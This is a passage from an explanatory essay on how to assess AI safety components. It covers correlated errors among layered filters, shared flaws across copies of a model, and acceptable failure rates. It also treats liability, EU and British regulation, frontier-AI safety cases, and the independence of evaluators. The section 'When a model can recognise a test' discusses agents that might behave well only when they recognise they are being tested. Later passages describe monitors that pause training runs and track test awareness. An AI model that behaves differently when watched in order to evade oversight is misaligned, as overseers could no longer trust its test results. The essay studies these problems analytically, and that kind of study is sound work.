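These percentages can't be used directly in the layering formula because they measure how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Two filters that both pass a dangerous request have necessarily made the same mistake, so an assessor needs to know how often the second filter errs when the first does. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a result closer to this. All 37 models in the study got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If the models had failed independently, there would almost certainly have been no such questions, even if each model got 70% of questions wrong. The official answer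 key may be wrong for some of the 160.

Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

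A safety system can instead block a request if *any* filter flags it. This blocks dangerous requests that only one filter detects, but it also blocks more harmless ones. Fifteen filters with independent 1% false alarm rates would block about 14% of harmless requests.

Shared mistakes can also distort the measurements. Kim and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marks the errors it shares with them as correct. A developer who uses one model to label the test cases for another may therefore report too low a miss rate. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers.

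Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing layers that work differently. The final system in the *Constitutional Classifiers* comparison combines a classifier that reads the conversation with a *probe*, a small program that reads the chatbot's internal signals. On past attacks, their scores were less closely related than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than either part alone. The researchers chose how much weight to give each part using the same test data, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, but they report that equal weights did nearly as well. Because the test used past attacks, it can't show how the pair would do against someone looking for requests that defeat both.

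### One flaw in every copy

Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient a year with a rare sign of eye disease. If each clinic has its own doctor, and each doctor independently has a 5% chance of overlooking the sign, about 50 patients go undiagnosed. The number will usually be between 36 and 64.

Now suppose that all the clinics use the same screening program, and there is a 5% chance that its training left it unable to recognise the sign. The average is still 50 missed patients, but there is a 95% chance that none are missed and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are. An assessor who compares only averages would rate the program and the doctors as equally safe.

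The patient also loses the benefit of a second opinion, because another copy of the program will make the same mistake on the same photograph, where a second doctor might notice what the first one missed. Similarly, a jailbreak that gets past a chatbot's classifier in one conversation will probably work in others, so an attacker needs to find it only once.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar effect in hiring, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of people would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. Part of this agreement is legitimate, since good judges would also agree about unsuitable applicants, but anyone the shared model wrongly rejects gets no interview at any firm.

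A developer can correct every copy of an AI model at once, whereas retraining 1,000 doctors would take years. A shared flaw is therefore most dangerous when it does great harm before anyone notices it.

### When a model can recognise a test

Every confidence bound assumes that a component behaves the same way in tests as in use. A pedestrian detector's behaviour will differ only if the images do. But some safeguards monitor an AI agent that might misbehave, and such an agent might behave well only when it recognises a test. In that case, 3,000 clean trials would put an upper bound only on how often it misbehaves in situations that look like tests, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't extend that bound to real use.

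Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

Neither finding shows that a model has used this ability to hide dangerous behaviour. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks. They can also check samples of the agent's actual work, but this finds failures only after they happen.

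## Who sets the acceptable failure rate and who answers for failures

Even if testers solved all these problems and knew that a pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 1,000, they still wouldn't know whether that is good enough. That depends on what else could do the job, what a safer design would cost and who would bear the risk. The usual rules for weighing these factors can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

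### Three rules for one braking system

Imagine a company that runs 100,000 driverless cars. In a million encounters a year, a pedestrian will die unless the car brakes in time. Human drivers would fail in 20 of them. The company's detector fails in 15, and needless braking kills 2 more people in rear-end collisions. Extra sensors would help, at a price:

| Option | Deaths a year | Added cost a year | Safer than human drivers? | As low as reasonably practicable? | At most 10 deaths? | At most 1 death? |
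|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | none | – | – | no | no |
| Detector alone | 17 | none | yes | no | no | no |
| Detector and second sensor | 7 | £20 million | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Detector, second and third sensor | 5 | £120 million | yes | more than required | yes | no |

If the cars were judged against human drivers, the company could start at once with the detector alone and save three lives a year. But whether the cars pass depends on which drivers they are compared with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for at least the safety of *careful and competent* drivers, and if such drivers would have caused only 10 deaths, the detector alone would fail. Once the company has passed, the comparison also gives it no reason to add the second sensor, which would save ten more people a year.

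British safety law generally requires employers to make risks *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Under a 1949 court decision about a coal mine, they may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The second sensor costs £2 million for each death it prevents, which is roughly how much the British government values preventing a road death, so the company has to fit it. The third costs £50 million per death, so the company could probably leave it out. If its price fell by 90%, the company might have to fit it, although the cars would be no more dangerous than before. The rule therefore requires companies to add precautions as they become cheaper, but it relies on cost and benefit estimates that usually come from the company.

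A fixed limit doesn't depend on the company's costs, and outsiders can check it against crash records. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation, about a third of the rate for American drivers given earlier, but a manufacturer may defend a different measure. The limit applies to the whole vehicle and doesn't set a miss rate for the detector.

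A limit that is too strict can lead to more deaths. A limit of one death a year would rule out every option in the table. If people then went back to driving themselves, 20 would die each year instead of 7.

These calculations all use totals, which don't show who is at risk. Suppose the detector and second sensor often fail to recognise wheelchairs, and 4 of the 7 deaths are among the 5,000 wheelchair users in the area. Each wheelchair user then has a 1 in 1,250 chance of being killed in a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk an industry may impose on any member of the public, with ALARP applying below that limit. The risk to wheelchair users would be eight times this limit, even though the cars would be much safer than human drivers overall.

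Rules for ordinary cars are much looser because a driver can still brake. UN Regulation 152 on emergency braking allows a system to fail up to 10% of its pedestrian test runs.

### The charge of a double standard

Herbert Diess would call even a tenth of Germany's road deaths a disaster if driverless cars caused them. Some researchers think such reactions hold machines to an unfairly high standard. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics demand explanations from AI that human experts couldn't give either, since people often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards.

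A stricter standard for machines can also delay improvements. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were far safer. In almost every scenario, early release saved more lives in the long run, sometimes hundreds of thousands. The model didn't include the possibility that early crashes would turn the public against the cars.

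Defenders of a stricter standard reply that a professional can be questioned, retrained and held liable. Questioning is less of an advantage than it seems. A driver can tell a court what she saw, but engineers can run a detector on the recorded images thousands of times, changing the pedestrian's coat or the light, to find out what caused the miss. The company must keep the recordings and hand them over for this to work. Retraining does not clearly favour either side, because a company can correct every copy of a detector at once but may introduce new misses.

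Pedestrians also don't choose the risk from a driverless taxi, unlike the passengers who decide to ride in it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. Psychologists later attributed much of this difference to dread and unfamiliarity. Pedestrians didn't choose the risk from human drivers either, so lack of consent can't by itself justify a stricter limit for the detector than for the driver it replaces. Lack of consent is a better argument for giving the public a say in the limit and for making whoever profits from the cars pay for the harm.

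Better reasons for a stricter standard are that self-driving cars all share the same flaws and that their miss rates may not hold in new conditions. They justify requiring the cars to be safer than human drivers, but only by a limited margin.

The charge of a double standard hardly applies to a chatbot's weapons classifier, because the classifier doesn't replace a person who did the same job. The alternatives to the classifier are a chatbot that refuses most biology questions or no chatbot.

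### Who pays and who is punished

After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She was supposed to be watching the road, but she hadn't designed the software or decided to switch off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

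Some newer rules move responsibility to the company. Under Britain's 2024 act, a person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, and the company that obtained the authorisation must answer to the regulator. The maker of the eye screener IDx-DR accepts liability for its diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash that happened with its driver-assistance system on, and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

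A revised EU directive on product liability covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for victims to prove one and they show that it is likely. A product is defective if it doesn't give the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody knows yet how courts will apply this definition to a detector with a published miss rate. A judge could treat each miss as a defect, or only a miss rate higher than the manufacturer declared.

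Liability also affects how safe a company makes its product. If the company in the table had to pay a little over £2 million for every death, it would save money by fitting the second sensor. If half the families couldn't prove their case, it would expect to pay about £1 million per death, and would save roughly £10 million a year by leaving the sensor out. Liability is even less effective against catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it little more reason to prevent an attack ten times worse than one that would bankrupt it. This is a reason to require approval in advance for components such as the weapons classifier.

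### When people treat an alert as a fact

Responsibility is also hard to assign when several people act on one alert. In Salon, the researchers Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson describe two American cases. In Baltimore in October 2025, Taki Allen, a 17-year-old student, had a bag of crisps in his pocket that a camera system flagged as a gun. Police drew their weapons, made him kneel and handcuffed him. In the other case, Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent five months in jail because facial recognition software had linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

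Allen's school did have a human check. According to the principal's letter to parents, security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal also reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police came even though staff had caught the error. Neither a test of the detector alone nor a test of how well the staff judged images would have revealed this weakness.

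Lungu and Johnson point out that vendors or agencies often set the alert threshold without telling the public. Courts, by contrast, state their standards of proof openly, and those standards become stricter as the consequences become more serious. Alerts could work the same way, with a low threshold for having someone look at the image again and a much higher one for sending armed officers. Detroit's police accepted a rule of this kind in 2024, when they settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested after a false face match. The police may no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone.

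### What current rules ask for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. It originally defined a safety component as any component that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council narrowed this definition in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to a recital, the term should cover only AI systems that could harm people's health and safety or damage property. A program that only saves fuel would presumably not count.

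The Omnibus also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for safety components built into products that other EU safety laws cover (European Parliament summary). The narrower definition applies from the later date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The Act doesn't set a number for accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the duty as an "appropriate level of accuracy", which developers must declare in the instructions along with how they measured it. The Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. Another article requires developers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, so the Act allows for some errors. The Act also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable",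 but doesn't specify who judges. In practice the developer usually does, at least at first.

These duties don't apply directly to every component. Cars and aircraft have their own approval systems, and the Act only requires the EU to take its principles into account when writing new rules for them. An eye screener is more likely to fall under the Act itself.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes close. An outside body has to assess them before sale. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, keep records of its safety decisions for a year, and always allow someone to correct it. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a component that stops learning before it leaves the factory. Cuatrecasas'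 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Omnibus amended this regulation too.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, voluntary guidance that extends older road-vehicle safety standards to AI. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, check the training data against those requirements, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose their own failure-rate targets. ISO 26262, one of the older standards, gives a target rate for random hardware faults, about one per 100 million hours for the most critical functions, but none for errors in a learned detector.

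The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. Developers must define the operating conditions, show that their data cover them, and estimate how much worse the component could perform on new data. The guidance excludes components that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal rules. The component's developer sets many of the figures, but the aircraft must still meet the usual limits, including at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

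| Rule | Number | Process | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developer's own, declared to users | Risk management and testing | Only through technical documents |
| Machinery Regulation | None for accuracy | Outside assessment and record-keeping | Only through technical documents |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manufacturer's own targets | Yes | Central |
| EASA guidance | Developer's estimates, within fixed limits for the aircraft | Detailed | Supports the process |
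| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Indicative limit for the vehicle | Audits and tests | Manufacturer must defend its safety claim |

None of these sets a miss rate for a learned component. That is reasonable up to a point, since the same miss rate can be harmless in one system and deadly in another. But the developer then has to work out the component's limit from the limit for the whole system, if there is one.

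### Safety cases for frontier AI

The most advanced general-purpose models have no limit on failures for the whole system. Developers are turning to safety cases, and Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify how much confidence one deserves. Their example includes the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack in one day, updating the safety case in five and shutting the model down in one.

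For illustration, they gave these three claims 60%, 90% and 80% confidence, which multiply to 43%. After they allowed for doubts about whether the evidence supported each claim and whether the claims supported the conclusion, the result fell to 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up all the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, gave 0%.

Under this arithmetic, a more thorough argument scores lower, because every further claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. The calculation also treats the claims as independent, though the same overstretched team might be responsible for all three steps. Assessors can adjust the result by hand, but then it depends on their judgement. New kinds of attack are a deeper problem, because nobody can estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has thought of, or be sure that monitoring would detect it. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the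 aviation standards that specify how much checking is enough for a given level of danger.

To make the estimates repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. This panel may be easier to inspect than a human one, but language models share many mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Barrett and colleagues still think the exercise improves safety cases because it exposes the weakest claims. They also recommend that outsiders search for flaws, and mention a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

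Some safety engineers think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most safety cases for frontier AI are started only when the model is finished and are based on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one step. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

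This has happened with conventional systems. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of successful flying.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes starting earlier. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

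The proposals cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, and automatically pause a run when a monitor raises a priority alert. They would also track how often models recognise tests, and stop if the rate exceeded a set threshold. That would address a weakness in every test-based bound, though the count could miss cases where a model recognises a test without revealing it. The guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI hasn't attached an acceptable probability of harm to them.

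### Who checks the developers' evidence

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage, several layers of protection, and a commitment to hold models back when they need more work. This is an advance, since *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) found no mention of guards or defence in depth in the company and national frameworks it examined. But the reviewers OpenAI names are an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

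Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, developers have to show that they meet it, and outside inspectors check. AI, by contrast, relies mainly on companies governing themselves.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But developers mostly show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, under which they choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this lets value judgements pass as technical ones. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model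 could have done the task. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but another developer could count the refusal as a failure and report a lower risk for the same behaviour. Martino Lena wants regulators to list the points where developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare the choices.

A 2025 California law lets developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence without fixing rules too early. The report also illustrates how small the pool of experts is, since one of its writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

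Governments may leave much of the checking to specialist evaluators, and companies usually pay for their own evaluations. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a good rating. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

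More than 200 researchers and evaluators have called for evaluators to control what they publish and to get the same access as a company's own safety staff. California passed two laws in 2026, one setting standards for verification organisations and one creating a register of evaluators. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an audit is only a legal requirement. Public regulators can also depend too much on the companies they oversee, as when the FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf.

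OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A shared standard would reduce the pressure to compromise on safety, but if the three companies control the body, they will set the limits for their own products.

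On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants society to decide how far AI may go but does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies. A regulator that adopted such a threshold now would have to rely on each company's own measurement to know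 whether a model had crossed it.
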